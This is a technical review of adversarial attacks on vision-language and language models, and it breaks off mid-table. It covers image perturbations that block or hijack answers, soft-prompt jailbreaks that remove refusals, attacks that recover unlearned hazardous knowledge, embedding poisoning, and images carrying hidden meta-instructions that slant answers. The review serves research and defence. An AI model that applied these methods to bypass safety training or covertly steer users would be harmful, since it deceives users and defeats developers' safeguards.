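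Wang and colleagues also reversed the roles of image and text. They optimised a soft prompt using a loss term that favours attention to the text, then appended it to the question and tested it with other images. It produced the target with 98% of unrelated images. Even ordinary PGD on the soft prompt reached 91%, so transfer was much easier in this direction, probably because the soft prompt has greater freedom.

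### Semantic Router: visible borders and 50 prompts

Like Multi-P, *Semantic Router* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains on varied prompts so that the perturbation transfers between them, but its task is harder. A single perturbation has to work on photographs that weren't used in training and produce a different target for each category, such as one sentence for trucks and another for mountains. The loss combines the usual loss on the correct target with a penalty when a competing target comes too close in probability.

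Two versions of the attack restrict where the perturbation can go, but hardly restrict its strength. The "frame" version is a border 6 pixels wide, or 7,056 pixels. The "corner" version is four patches of 20 by 20 pixels, or 1,600 pixels. These numbers fit an image 300 pixels square, of which the frame covers about 8% and the corners about 2%. Inside these areas the pattern can use the full range of pixel values, and the rest of the photograph stays unchanged.

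A person would see such a border, though it might not look suspicious around a web advertisement. A faint perturbation at 16/255 can change every pixel, but only slightly. Neither limit is simply stricter than the other, so a higher success rate under one does not make it the better attack. The tasks also differ. Attention Hijacking optimises each photograph separately for a single target, so its scores don't reflect the added difficulty of multiple targets. With a frame on Qwen2.5-VL, the ASR fell from 93% for two targets to 66% for five and 31% for nine.

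Most of the experiments use one instruction, "Describe this image". Li and colleagues also trained perturbations on 50 prompts and tested them on 10 others, including questions about the main colours and what might happen next. The average attack success rate was 84% on both Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, but 14% on LLaVA-1.5. All 10 test prompts make sense for almost any photograph, so they are closer to CroPA's general questions than to a question about a child who is not in the picture.

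The smaller corner patches did better than the frame on the two vulnerable models, averaging 94% compared with 74%. More pixels evidently did not help with new prompts, although they did when the perturbation had to handle many targets.

Li and colleagues suggest that LLaVA resists the attack because its developers kept the vision encoder frozen, which leaves image and text less closely connected than in the newer models. Its low score may also mean that the optimisation never succeeded on the 50 training prompts, for which they report no separate results. But which model looks most robust to a change of question depends on the attack. In the graded tests, LLaVA's ASR on unrelated questions under ordinary PGD was 24%, compared with 4% for InternVL-2.5 and 2% for Qwen2.5-VL.

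## ProAda: an image that blocks some questions and allows others

Luo and colleagues suggested that altering a photograph with CroPA could protect someone's privacy, but the model would then answer "unknown" to harmless questions too. In *Leave My Images Alone*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026) altered photographs so that models refuse any question about them. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on a standard set of questions fell from 92% to 3–4%. A website that uses a VLM to tag photographs would mostly be unable to tag these images.

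Bai, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Answer It or Not?*, try to block only some questions about an image. Their method, ProAda (for "prompt-adapted"), alters a photograph so that the model answers "unknown" when asked how old a woman in the picture is, but still answers when asked whether there is a building.

### Two objectives for one image

ProAda optimises a single image perturbation $\delta_v$ for two kinds of instruction. For intrusive instructions, it uses CroPA's min-max objective, usually with "unknown" as the target text. For an ordinary instruction $q_g$, the target is the model's own answer to the unaltered photograph, $f(x, q_g)$:

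$$\min_{\delta_v} \; \mathcal{L}(x + \delta_v, \, q_g, \, f(x, q_g)).$$

An untargeted attack would raise this loss, whereas ProAda lowers it to keep the answer as it was. Ordinary instructions get no prompt perturbation.

Each of the 1,650 iterations updates the image with a step on an intrusive instruction. Every ninth iteration adds a step on an ordinary instruction, for a total of 184 such steps. Every fifth iteration also computes a proposed change of 0.005 to each number in the intrusive instruction's embedding, in the direction that makes "unknown" less likely.

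### Keeping the learned prompt intrusive

CroPA can let a perturbation move a prompt's embedding anywhere, because its image should make the model produce the target output after every instruction. In ProAda, this freedom can make the two training objectives conflict. If the embedding of an intrusive question moves close to those of ordinary questions, one objective trains the image to make the model answer "unknown" there, while the other trains it to allow a normal answer.

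In the toy example for CroPA, the effect of $v_1$ grows with the instruction's $t$, while $v_2$ works equally well on every instruction. If an intrusive question has $t = 3$ and an ordinary one has $t = 0$, putting the whole budget into $v_1$ blocks only the intrusive question. Putting it into $v_2$ also blocks the ordinary question, which should be allowed.

An opponent who can lower $t$ from 3 to 1 pushes the attacker towards $v_2$. This helps in CroPA, but here it produces an image that blocks every question, which would conflict with the objective for ordinary questions. If a rule keeps the opponent from lowering $t$ below 2.5, the attacker has no reason to switch to $v_2$.

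ProAda's rule is a support-vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two sets of labelled points with a boundary as far as possible from the nearest points on each side. In its linear form, it labels a point $z$ as intrusive if $w \cdot z + b > 0$, where $w$ and $b$ are set by training. Bai and colleagues train it on about 20% of their prompts before they optimise any image. The optimisation keeps a proposed embedding if the SVM labels it intrusive, and otherwise continues with the previous embedding. A language model could not judge the updated prompts instead, because their vectors no longer correspond to words.

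The SVM labels about 90% of real prompts correctly in the main experiments, and Bai and colleagues found that higher accuracy brought little further benefit. Its accuracy on perturbed embeddings is harder to judge, because these lie away from all the real prompts and have no true label to check against. However, the optimisation is not specifically designed to fool the SVM, which should make serious errors less common.

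### Blocked and preserved answers

The test used 200 photographs covering 24 categories of private information, including passports, receipts, faces, medicines and signatures. With help from GPT-4o, Bai and colleagues wrote ten intrusive questions for each category. They took 190 ordinary questions from Luo and colleagues' list. The optimisation used 20% of the intrusive questions and 5% of the ordinary ones, and the evaluation used the full lists. The model was BLIP-2, and the perturbation limit was 16/255.

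An intrusive question counts as blocked only if the model answers "unknown". An ordinary question counts as preserved if the new answer has a BERTScore above 0.9 against the original answer. BERTScore measures how similar two texts are by comparing a language model's embeddings of their words.

| Method (questions used to make the image) | Intrusive questions blocked | Ordinary answers preserved |
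|---|---|---|
| CroPA (intrusive) | 91.3% | 55.3% |
| CroPA (all) | 93.8% | 43.1% |
| Multi-P (intrusive) | 84.0% | 82.0% |
| Multi-P (all) | 88.5% | 77.8% |
| ProAda | 93.0% | 92.4% |

ProAda blocks slightly more than CroPA trained on the same intrusive questions, and its preservation rate is 37 percentage points higher. But CroPA is a weak baseline for preservation because it is designed to spread one answer to every instruction. Multi-P preserves 82.0% with no prompt perturbation and no objective for ordinary questions. ProAda's lead over Multi-P is still useful, at 9 points on blocking and 10 on preservation, but the preservation lead is much smaller than the one over CroPA.

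The two rows marked "all" are odd because these attacks apparently trained the image to make the model answer "unknown" to ordinary questions as well, yet Multi-P preserved 77.8% of the ordinary answers and CroPA 43.1%. In Luo and colleagues' tests on BLIP-2, CroPA made the model answer "unknown" to 86% of general questions, which would leave at most about 14% preserved.

Perhaps the attacks were weaker in this experiment, or perhaps the preservation test is too lenient. Many of the ordinary questions need only a "yes" or a "no". These words appear in similar contexts, so their embeddings may be similar enough for a reversed answer to pass. Bai and colleagues call a threshold of 0.9 exceptionally strict because even the best translation systems typically score below it, but a translation is a whole sentence that can differ from the reference in many more ways than a one-word answer can. Exact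 matching on the short answers would show whether the test is too lenient.

When Bai and colleagues made the images on LLaVA-1.5 instead, ProAda blocked 98.3% of intrusive questions but preserved only 77.6% of ordinary answers. Results also depended heavily on the target text. On BLIP-2, "I am sorry" blocked 98.5% of intrusive questions and preserved 97.3% of ordinary answers, but "metaphor", CroPA's most successful target in the main comparison on OpenFlamingo, blocked 35.5% and preserved 80.0%.

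### What the prompt perturbation adds

Bai and colleagues removed the parts of the method one at a time to see what each contributed. The complete version in this comparison takes the same number of steps on both kinds of question, so its scores differ from those in the main result.

| Version | Blocked | Preserved |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt perturbation | 65.0% | 89.1% |
| Prompt perturbation without the classifier | 71.5% | 61.7% |
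| Prompt perturbation with the classifier | 80.6% | 95.5% |

Without the classifier, the prompt perturbation raises blocking by 6.5 points but lowers preservation by 27 points, as one would expect if perturbed intrusive prompts were becoming similar to ordinary ones. With the classifier, it raises blocking by 15.6 points, and preservation improves too. The limit on the learned prompt therefore seems to matter at least as much as the prompt itself.

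The first row may be wrong, however. Its two scores and their average, 77.1%, are identical to those Bai and colleagues report elsewhere for the complete method with "maybe" as the target. This could be a coincidence, but a copying error seems more likely. If so, the prompt perturbation might actually contribute more or less than 15.6 points.

The gain from the prompt perturbation may also be smaller at the default settings. Changing from equal numbers of intrusive and ordinary steps to nine intrusive steps for each ordinary one raised blocking from 80.6% to 93.0%, nearly as large a gain as the one from the prompt perturbation. With no ordinary steps, the method is CroPA if it uses a prompt perturbation and Multi-P if it doesn't, and their blocking rates differ by only 7 points.

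### Questions that played no part in training

Bai and colleagues describe the test questions as mostly unseen, so overlap with the training questions can inflate the blocking rate only slightly. If the model answered "unknown" to every training question, and these made up 20% of the test, the blocking rate on the other questions would be (93.0 − 20) / 80, or 91.3%.

The same calculation for ordinary questions gives 92.0%, but more than 5% of the ordinary questions tested may also have been used in the optimisation. The test produced 9,420 results for 200 images, or about 47 per image, split evenly between the two kinds of question. Each image was therefore tested on about 24 of the 190 ordinary questions. If these included all ten or so used in the optimisation, the rate on the others could be as low as 87%.

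A bigger weakness is that the unseen questions closely resemble the seen ones. The nudity category repeats the ten questions about people's bodies word for word, so a question held out from one category may be a training question in the other. Many more questions follow a template, such as whether a passport number, phone number or licence plate is partially obscured. The high blocking rate shows that ProAda works across this list, but it is weaker evidence that ProAda would block a stranger who asks in their own words, or who asks for a detailed description without mentioning the private fact.

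The boundary between the lists is also debatable. "How many people's faces are visible in this image?" is listed as intrusive, while "How many people are captured in the image?" is listed as ordinary. The ordinary list even includes a question about the socioeconomic context the image implies.

Bai and colleagues say they are the first to explore images of this kind, but Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Who Can See Through You?*, had already optimised images to make a model refuse private questions and answer others. They minimise a weighted sum of two losses. One makes refusals such as "Unknown" more likely after private questions, and the other makes them less likely after ordinary questions. They do not perturb the prompt, and they limit changes to the image to only 6/255. They also keep seen and unseen questions apart.

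InstructBLIP answered 14% of the private questions used to make the image and 32% of those held out. Another model, Otter, answered 12% and 36%. The protection thus carried over to new questions, but the models answered these two to three times as often. Ordinary questions showed no such gap, and InstructBLIP answered more than 92% of them whether or not the optimisation had used them. However, Fan and colleagues count any answer to an ordinary question, even a wrong one, although ProAda aims to preserve the original answer.

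An image can also be made to block only some questions without any training on ordinary ones. In *PrivMark*, Xing, Akbari and colleagues (2026) compare a model's internal states when it refuses a question about someone's race, age or weight with its states when it answers. They average the difference over thousands of examples, then optimise the image to shift the model's states in that direction. On LLaVA-1.5, the refusal rate for such questions rose from 2.8% to 72.7%, while accuracy on ordinary questions fell only from 62.3% to 58.1%.

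The trade-off was worse when the image also had to keep these attributes out of general descriptions, which requires a second, nearly perpendicular direction. With an image optimised for both aims, the refusal rate was 53.2% and accuracy on ordinary questions was 43.6%. The perturbation limit was 26/255, well above ProAda's.

### Relying on the protection

ProAda's protection, like CroPA's attack, is weak on models other than the one used to make the image. When Bai and colleagues gave InstructBLIP the images they had made on BLIP-2, it answered "unknown" to only 9.6% of intrusive questions. They tried five established techniques for improving transfer between models, and the best raised this to 17.3%.

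The untargeted figures look better, with 53.8% of InstructBLIP's answers to intrusive questions differing from the originals, though a reworded answer can still disclose someone's age or address. On LLaVA-1.5, only 10.4% of the answers changed, so a stranger would get the same answer as before to about nine in ten intrusive questions.

PrivMark's transfer to hosted models was also modest. GPT-4o mentioned personal attributes 20.3% less often when describing images altered using LLaVA-1.5, but random noise of the same strength reduced mentions by 13.2%. *Imperceptible and Reversible Adversarial Examples against Vision-Language Models for Privacy Protection* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that is also meant to work on unknown models and prompts, and that lets the owner later recover the original from the altered image.

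A stranger who does use the right model can change the image before asking about it. Bai and colleagues tested five such changes on ProAda and on CroPA trained on intrusive questions:

| Change to the altered image | CroPA, blocked / preserved | ProAda, blocked / preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% / 55.3% | 93.0% / 92.4% |
| Rotation | 51.8% / 64.9% | 62.0% / 79.6% |
| Gaussian filter | 74.0% / 59.0% | 81.8% / 79.4% |
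| Fewer colour levels | 73.2% / 59.0% | 81.4% / 80.0% |
| Noise | 70.9% / 59.1% | 80.1% / 79.2% |
| Brightness | 74.0% / 58.1% | 81.8% / 79.1% |

ProAda keeps more of its blocking than CroPA under all five changes, but after a rotation 38% of intrusive questions get an answer other than "unknown". CroPA's preservation rises under every change, presumably because the changes weaken a perturbation that was disrupting ordinary answers, while ProAda's preservation falls by about 13 points. ProAda may not be responsible for all of that fall, since rotating an unaltered photograph can also change a model's answers. Bai and colleagues do not report how much it does.

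The tests leave out compression and resizing, which many websites apply to every upload. For PrivMark on LLaVA-1.5, shrinking the image by a tenth hardly changed the refusal rate, but mild JPEG compression cut it from 72.7% to 44.8%, and stronger compression cut it to 23.7%. A stranger can also add noise on purpose. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, a moderate amount reduced refusals from over 90% to almost none. It also lowered the model's accuracy on clean images from 92% to about 80%, a loss that someone searching for private details might well accept.

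A blocking rate of 93% offers limited protection against someone who asks several questions. If failures were independent, a stranger who asked ten intrusive questions about one photograph would get at least one answer other than "unknown" about half the time (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52). In practice, failures probably cluster on certain photographs, and some of the answers that get through will be wrong. But the stranger can keep a copy of the image and try again with another model, and the owner cannot improve the protection on that copy.

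Xing and colleagues warn that telling users PrivMark guarantees privacy would claim more than they measured, and the same is true of ProAda. ProAda could still hinder someone who runs thousands of photographs through one known open-weight model without checking the results, but someone interested in a single photograph could easily get around it.

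## Soft-prompt attacks on language models

CroPA and ProAda learn vectors in embedding space and discard them once the image is finished. In many attacks on text-only language models, the attacker keeps the learned vectors and feeds them to the model. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) used such vectors to make safety-trained models answer requests they would normally refuse, and to recover facts that developers had tried to remove from a model.

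### The objective and the update

The attacker places a short sequence of learned vectors $p$ after the embedding $e$ of an instruction and keeps the model's weights fixed. The target text $T$ is the opening of a response that agrees to the request, beginning with a phrase such as "Sure, here is". For one instruction, the objective is

$$\min_{p} \; \mathcal{L}([e; p], T).$$

The attack minimises the same loss as prompt tuning, but with a different target. It relies on the model being less likely to refuse once it has begun its response by agreeing.

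Each step moves every number in $p$ by the same amount $\alpha$:

$$p^{t+1} = p^t - \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_p \mathcal{L}).$$

This is a targeted PGD step without the projection. Schwinn and colleagues also tried plain gradient descent, momentum and Adam, but the signed update was the most stable.

The attack does not limit the size of the vectors, so it needs no projection step. The aim was to find the worst output the model could produce, and a limit might have ruled it out. In image attacks, a limit on the perturbation also keeps the picture looking normal to a person, but this reason does not apply to prompt embeddings because people don't see them.

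A universal version learns one $p$ for $N$ instructions, each with its own target:

$$\min_{p} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}([e_i; p], T_i).$$

It resembles Multi-P, with a soft prompt in place of the image perturbation.

### One learned prompt and 390 new requests

Schwinn and colleagues trained universal soft prompts of one, five and twenty vectors on 130 harmful instructions and tested them on 390 others. The ranges below span the three prompt lengths. In the first column of results, an instruction is counted if any version of the soft prompt saved during optimisation worked on it. In the second, it is counted only if the final version worked.

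| ASR on 390 unseen instructions | Any saved version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 98.5–100% | 67–90% |
| Vicuna | 98% | 84–86% |
| LlamaGuard | 99.5–100% | 97–98% |
| Mistral | 98% | 98% |

The second column is the better measure of what one learned prompt can do. On Llama 2, a single vector, the size of one token's embedding, worked on 90% of the new instructions, while twenty vectors worked on only 67%. Versions from earlier in the optimisation also did better than the final ones. Both results suggest that the attack can overfit its training instructions.

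Llama 2 is also the most informative of the four models. The Mistral model is a base version without safety training, and LlamaGuard only classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The attack did not significantly increase the toxicity of Vicuna's responses.

The scoring was lenient, because a response counted as a success if it contained none of the listed refusal phrases. According to the appendix, the model generated 100 tokens after the instruction, the learned vectors and the target text. If the target text's agreeable opening was part of the model's input, it may have caused some of the successes.

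### Later measurements of the same attack

These figures describe models from 2023, and later studies report more mixed results. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, reran the attack on four models, with a separate soft prompt for each of 520 instructions. They counted a response as harmful only if both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 judged it harmful. The success rate ranged from 18% to 49%.

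The measured success rate depended heavily on the scoring method. On Llama 3.2, 83% of the responses contained no refusal phrase, but the judges agreed that only 18% were harmful. Across all the attacks in the study, the responses wrongly counted as successes included endlessly repeated text, harmless lists and refusals in another language. On Llama 2, checking for refusal phrases undercounted successes, giving 41% compared with 49% from the judges, because a harmful response can include a warning that contains one of the phrases.

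Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, found higher rates with a more generous count. They generated 20 responses to each of 100 harmful requests and counted a request if any of the 20 was unsafe. They also tested adding random noise to the prompt embedding.

| Requests with an unsafe response | No attack | Soft prompt | Random noise |
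|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 8% | 58% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5B) | 13% | 95% | 100% |
| Phi-4-mini | 16% | 75% | 100% |
| GLM-4 (9B) | 56% | 88% | 100% |
| SmolLM3 (3B) | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral (7B) | 99% | 70% | 100% |

The soft prompt made a large difference on the models that usually refused. On Mistral it did worse than no attack, so an optimised prompt can evidently interfere with an answer the model would have given anyway.

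Random noise, which uses no gradients, did better than the soft prompt. The comparison somewhat favours the noise because it needed more than 20 attempts on some requests, although Dubey and colleagues observed that extra attempts did not help the other methods. The result strengthens the case for testing CroPA with random prompt perturbations, which might provide some of the benefit of optimised ones.

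Later work also reverses Schwinn and colleagues' finding that a soft prompt removes refusals more effectively than fine-tuning. In their tests on Llama 2, fine-tuning for 50 steps on 100 harmful conversations removed refusals for 88.8% of the instructions, while a universal soft prompt reached 93.6% after 90 steps and used less memory. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) searched 40 configurations of each attack on each of 21 open-weight models. It scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 and rejected configurations that lowered the model's score on a test of general ability by more than 10%. Full fine-tuning averaged 0.82 and the most effective fine-tuning method 0.84. The embedding attack raised harmfulness only mildly on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Schwinn and colleagues' small fine-tuning baseline may explain the difference.

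Researchers also use embedding attacks to estimate how robust a model is. In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025), embedding attacks and direct prompting predicted the success of a full set of attacks with a correlation of 0.87, using about a thousandth of the computation.

### Recovering "unlearned" facts

Developers sometimes try to make a trained model forget something, such as copyrighted text or dangerous knowledge. Schwinn and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 that its developers had fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter. They again optimised the soft prompt to make the model begin its reply with an agreeable opening that did not contain the answer.

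The original Llama 2 answered 19 of 55 questions about the books correctly, and the "unlearned" version answered 2. Under the best attack, which used a single universal vector and also read predictions from the model's intermediate layers, the unlearned version answered 17. With the final layer alone, it answered 14.

However, the original model had only one attempt at each question, while the attack had 100, one at each optimisation step. Sampling 100 varied responses from the unlearned model without any attack produced the right answer to 28% of the questions, so repeated sampling alone recovers much of the information. The vectors still helped, since 9.7% of the attempts that produced the agreeable opening contained the right answer, compared with 3.6% of the ordinary samples.

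A vector trained on a quarter of the questions also recovered answers to 28.6% of the rest. On TOFU, a benchmark of invented facts, embedding attacks raised the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from below 0.3 to about 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of test on a much larger scale in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama 3 and tried 11 attacks on each of the 65 resulting models, one of which another group had released. They used only universal attacks because a perturbation fitted to one question might force the right answer out of a model that does not know it.

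None of the eight methods withstood every attack. Fine-tuning was again the strongest attack, restoring more than 30 percentage points of accuracy within 16 steps in every model that had remained useful for other tasks. The embedding attack was weaker, but it tended to succeed on the same models as ordinary text attacks, so an evaluator with access to the weights could use it to look for weaknesses that a text attack might later exploit. Its success correlated less strongly with that of a set of private attacks from the UK AI Security Institute.

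### Why the attack needs open weights

The attacker needs the model's weights to compute the gradient, and cannot send the finished vectors to a hosted service that accepts only text. If the attacker typed in the vectors' values, the service would treat the digits as text and convert them into different embeddings.

An attack made of real tokens can be tried on other models, because any chat service accepts text. Schwinn and colleagues describe an earlier method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses gradients from open models to choose a suffix of real tokens. Some of these suffixes also worked on large closed models. Learned vectors have no common format across models. Another model may use vectors of a different length, and even if the length is the same, a vector would have a different meaning under that model's embedding table.

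Dubey and colleagues' attack uses random noise instead of gradients, but the attacker must still be able to change the embeddings. In *Embedding Poisoning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the attacker publishes a copy of an open model with extra code in its files. When a user types a harmful request, the code shifts the embeddings of certain words before the rest of the model processes them, leaving the weights and the typed text unchanged. The attack succeeded in 96% of tests on six models. It works through an ordinary text box, but only if the attacker controls the software behind it.

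### Rounding a vector to the nearest word

An attacker could try to get around this barrier by replacing each learned vector with the nearest real token and typing the result, but the typed tokens may not have the same effect. The two-word vocabulary from the discussion of CroPA has embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1). Suppose the model produces the target text whenever the two numbers in the appended vector add up to more than 1.5. Each word's numbers add up to 1, so neither word triggers it.

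The attacker starts from the first word, (1, 0), with a step of 0.2. Raising either number lowers the loss, so the signed update raises both. After two steps the vector is (1.4, 0.4), its sum is 1.8, and the attack succeeds. The nearest word is still (1, 0), and rounding to it brings the sum back to 1. Further steps don't help, because the first number stays larger than the second.

Rounding can also miss a word that works. If the vocabulary had a third word at (−0.4, 2), its sum of 1.6 would be enough, but (1.4, 0.4) is much closer to the first word.

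*Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) describes PEZ, which rounds to real tokens during the optimisation. PEZ keeps a continuous vector, computes the loss at the nearest real token, and uses the gradient from that loss to update the vector. In the example, the loss at the first word stays high, so both of the vector's coordinates keep rising. After 25 steps the vector is (6, 5), the third word is now the nearest by a tiny margin, and the attack succeeds with a real word. PEZ performed poorly for jailbreaking in the paper's tests.

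Evidence from a real model resembles the two-word case. *Steerable by Design* (2026) reports an attack on a language model trained to make its output easy to control. A soft prompt cut the score for the intended concept from 1.33 to 0.38. The attack had little effect when it could use only weighted averages of real tokens, and none when each average was replaced with its most heavily weighted token.

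### Nearest words and what a prompt does

The nearest words can also be misleading as a description of a soft prompt. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, trained soft prompts for five classification tasks on GPT-2 while keeping them close to a piece of irrelevant text. If $c$ is the embedding of that text and $n$ its number of tokens, the objective is

$$\min_{p} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(p) + \frac{\gamma}{n} \|p - c\|_2^2 ,$$

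where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the pull towards the text. They used 62 texts, including instructions for other tasks and a line of computer code.

On four of the five tasks, the words nearest to the soft prompt overlapped with the chosen text by at least 94%, and accuracy was at most 2% lower than with an unrestricted soft prompt. One prompt sorted news articles by topic with 89% accuracy, though its nearest words were an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Prompts whose nearest words correctly described the task did no better than those whose nearest words were irrelevant to it. The loss of accuracy was smallest in the largest version of GPT-2.

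Khashabi and colleagues explain this by noting that the region around each token in embedding space contains infinitely many vectors, and that a deep network can respond very differently to two vectors in the same region. They also warn that someone could describe a harmful soft prompt to customers using the innocent words nearest to it.

In CroPA's decoding test, Luo and colleagues found that every perturbed vector remained closest to its original token. The test therefore does not show how the model interprets those vectors. The model may still treat a perturbed question about buses as a question about buses, or it may treat it as something quite different. Researchers could test this directly by giving the model the unaltered photograph with each perturbed prompt and comparing its answers with those it gives to the original prompts.

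Li and colleagues show that a perturbed prompt can keep much of its meaning. Their attack, Prompt Embedding Optimization (PEO), perturbs the instruction's existing vectors and penalises moving them far from the originals. Schwinn and colleagues had avoided changing these vectors because they expected it to lower response quality. After PEO, every vector still rounds to its original token, as in CroPA. Both judges rated 64% of the responses as harmful answers to the original request, and only 19% fell into a group that included empty, off-topic and nonsensical text. A prompt whose vectors all round to their original tokens may therefore keep its meaning or perform an unrelated task.

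### Comparison with CroPA

PEO also helps to separate the differences between a soft-prompt attack and CroPA. Leaving out PEO's penalty, the three objectives for a targeted attack are

$$\min_{p} \mathcal{L}([e; p], T), \qquad \min_{\delta_t} \mathcal{L}(e + \delta_t, T), \qquad \min_{\delta_v} \max_{\delta_t} \mathcal{L}(x + \delta_v, e + \delta_t, T).$$

| | Soft-prompt attack | PEO | CroPA |
|---|---|---|---|
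| Place of the learned vectors | After the instruction | Added to the instruction's vectors | Added to the instruction's vectors |
| Their effect on the target text | More likely | More likely | Less likely |
| After the optimisation | Attacker keeps them | Attacker keeps them | Attacker discards them |
| Input that carries the attack | Vectors | Vectors | An image |

CroPA changes the prompt embeddings, as PEO does, but to raise the loss on the target output rather than lower it. Suppose the target has a loss of 3 under some instruction. A soft-prompt attacker adjusts the embeddings until the loss is 0.3, then saves them. A CroPA attacker adjusts them until the loss is 5, alters the image to bring the loss back down, and eventually discards the adjusted embeddings. Supplying them with the finished image would make the attack less likely to work.

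In an untargeted attack, CroPA's prompt perturbation minimises a loss, as a soft prompt does, but it still opposes the attack.

The term "soft-prompt method" therefore describes only part of CroPA's procedure. CroPA optimises continuous vectors in the embedding space of a frozen model, and Luo and colleagues reasonably call these "learnable prompts". But the term implies that a learned prompt produces the output, as happens in Schwinn and colleagues' attack but not in CroPA. It fits *Attention Hijacking* much better, because the soft prompt there stayed attached to the question during testing.

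Among methods for language models, CroPA is closer to latent adversarial training, one of the defences Che and colleagues test. In this defence, the developer perturbs a model's internal vectors to provoke bad behaviour and trains the weights so that the model behaves well anyway. Like CroPA's prompt perturbations, these perturbations are used only during training.

A service can block soft-prompt attacks by accepting prompts only as text and checking that nobody has tampered with its embedding layer, but neither measure would stop an adversarial image made with CroPA.

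## Self-interpreting images: delivering a soft prompt through pixels

Self-interpreting images use pixels to produce the effect of a soft prompt in someone else's VLM. Zhang and colleagues made them to steer the sentiment, style or viewpoint of a VLM's answers while the model still answers the user's questions. They circulated the work in 2024 as *Soft Prompts Go Hard* and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025.

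In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a user shows LLaVA a chart of a falling stock price and asks how the fall might affect investor confidence. With the original chart, LLaVA answers that investors may become worried. With an altered chart, it describes the fall as a chance to buy at a lower price. They call the hidden slant a meta-instruction. A fixed answer like those CroPA produces would soon make this user suspicious.

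### Copying the effect of a typed instruction

The idea builds on *Image Hijacks* (2023), in which Bailey, Ong and colleagues tried, among other things, to make LLaVA answer as though the Eiffel Tower had moved to Rome. A typed instruction to do this works well, so they looked for an image with the same effect.

An earlier group tried the obvious approach of altering an image until its visual tokens matched the instruction's embedding, but could not get the vectors close enough to change the model's behaviour. Bailey and colleagues informally confirmed the problem. Researchers call the separation between image and text vectors the modality gap.

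Bailey and colleagues matched the model's outputs instead, a method they call prompt matching. Let $s$ be the secret instruction, $x_0$ an ordinary image and $M(x, q)$ the model's probabilities for each next token. The objective is

$$\min_{x} \sum_{q} \mathrm{CE}\big(M(x, q), \; M(x_0, [s; q])\big),$$

where CE is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the two sets of probabilities agree. The second term is the model's own output when the secret instruction comes before the user's question. The image's vectors can be nothing like the instruction's, as long as the output is the same.

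The method compares probabilities because the model often gives the same answer whether or not $s$ is in the prompt. For example, the model still answers "Washington" when asked for the capital of the United States, but the instruction about the tower may slightly change the probabilities of other words. Bailey and colleagues could therefore train on 52,000 everyday instructions unrelated to the tower, along with 30,000 requests to repeat the previous sentence.

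They tested the images on 20 questions whose answers depend on where the tower is:

| Input to LLaVA | Answers that place the tower in Rome |
|---|---|
| Typed instruction | 100% |
| Image with no limit on the pixels | 85% |
| Image with a limit of 64/255 | 70% |
| 32/255 | 40% |
| 16/255 | 10% |
| 8/255 | 5% |
| 4/255 or less | 0% |

Some of the successes required an inference, such as naming the Tiber as the river beside the tower. Each answer counts for five percentage points, so the figures are rough, but the pixel limit clearly matters a lot. Replacing the typed instruction with an unrestricted image lowered the success rate by 15 points, and limiting pixel changes to 16/255 lowered it by another 75. At the same limit, an image that forced one fixed sentence worked 99% of the time.

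Matching the vectors directly can sometimes work. *An Image Is Worth Ten Thousand Words* (2025) describes an attack that first finds a prompt that makes a VLM write at length, then alters an image to bring its visual tokens closer to that prompt's embedding. Most of the tokens moved closer, and the altered images led the VLM to produce long outputs. A partial match may be enough here, since almost any long text counts as a success.

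### Training on slanted answers

Prompt matching copies the model's response to a typed instruction, so it isn't useful when the model doesn't follow that instruction, such as a request to answer in Spanish. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by taking their target answers from a stronger model.

Zhang and colleagues chose 15 photographs and had GPT-4 models write 100 questions about each one, then answer them in line with the meta-instruction, for example with a positive slant. If automatic checks found that fewer than 80% of the answers followed the meta-instruction, the team generated a new set. They used 40 of each photograph's questions for training and the other 60 for testing.

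With $y_i$ as the slanted answer to question $q_i$, the objective is

$$\min_{\|\delta_v\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \sum_{i=1}^{40} \mathcal{L}(x + \delta_v, q_i, y_i).$$

This method is Multi-P with a different target for each question. In Multi-P, the image can get the model to output the single target $T$ by making it ignore the question. Here, ignoring the question gives a high loss, because an answer about the best season to visit a lake is wrong for a question about the mountains behind it. Each target is both relevant and slanted, so minimising the ordinary loss optimises the image for both properties without a separate term for either.

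Behaviour matching, the more general method in *Image Hijacks*, allows a different target for each question, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as producing fixed text when they contrast it with their own method. Bailey and colleagues used it to make LLaVA repeat the user's words inside a command to send an email, which succeeded in 90% of tests at 16/255. Zhang and colleagues' 2025 objective has the same form, so the main novelty of their method is the training data.

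The default perturbation limit was 32/255, twice the limit in most of the CroPA experiments. Each image took 2,000 steps and 1 to 3.5 hours to make.

### How often the answers follow the meta-instruction

The tests covered 12 meta-instructions on three open models. Classifiers checked the sentiment, formality and language of the answers. ChatGPT checked for political bias and promotion of the cryptocurrency Bitconnect, and a text search checked for a planted web address.

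Three of the 12 meta-instructions ask for neutral, formal or English answers, which the models mostly give anyway. The table shows the other nine. Each cell gives the share of answers that matched the meta-instruction with a clean image, with a clean image plus a typed instruction, and with the altered image alone.

| Clean / typed / altered image | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
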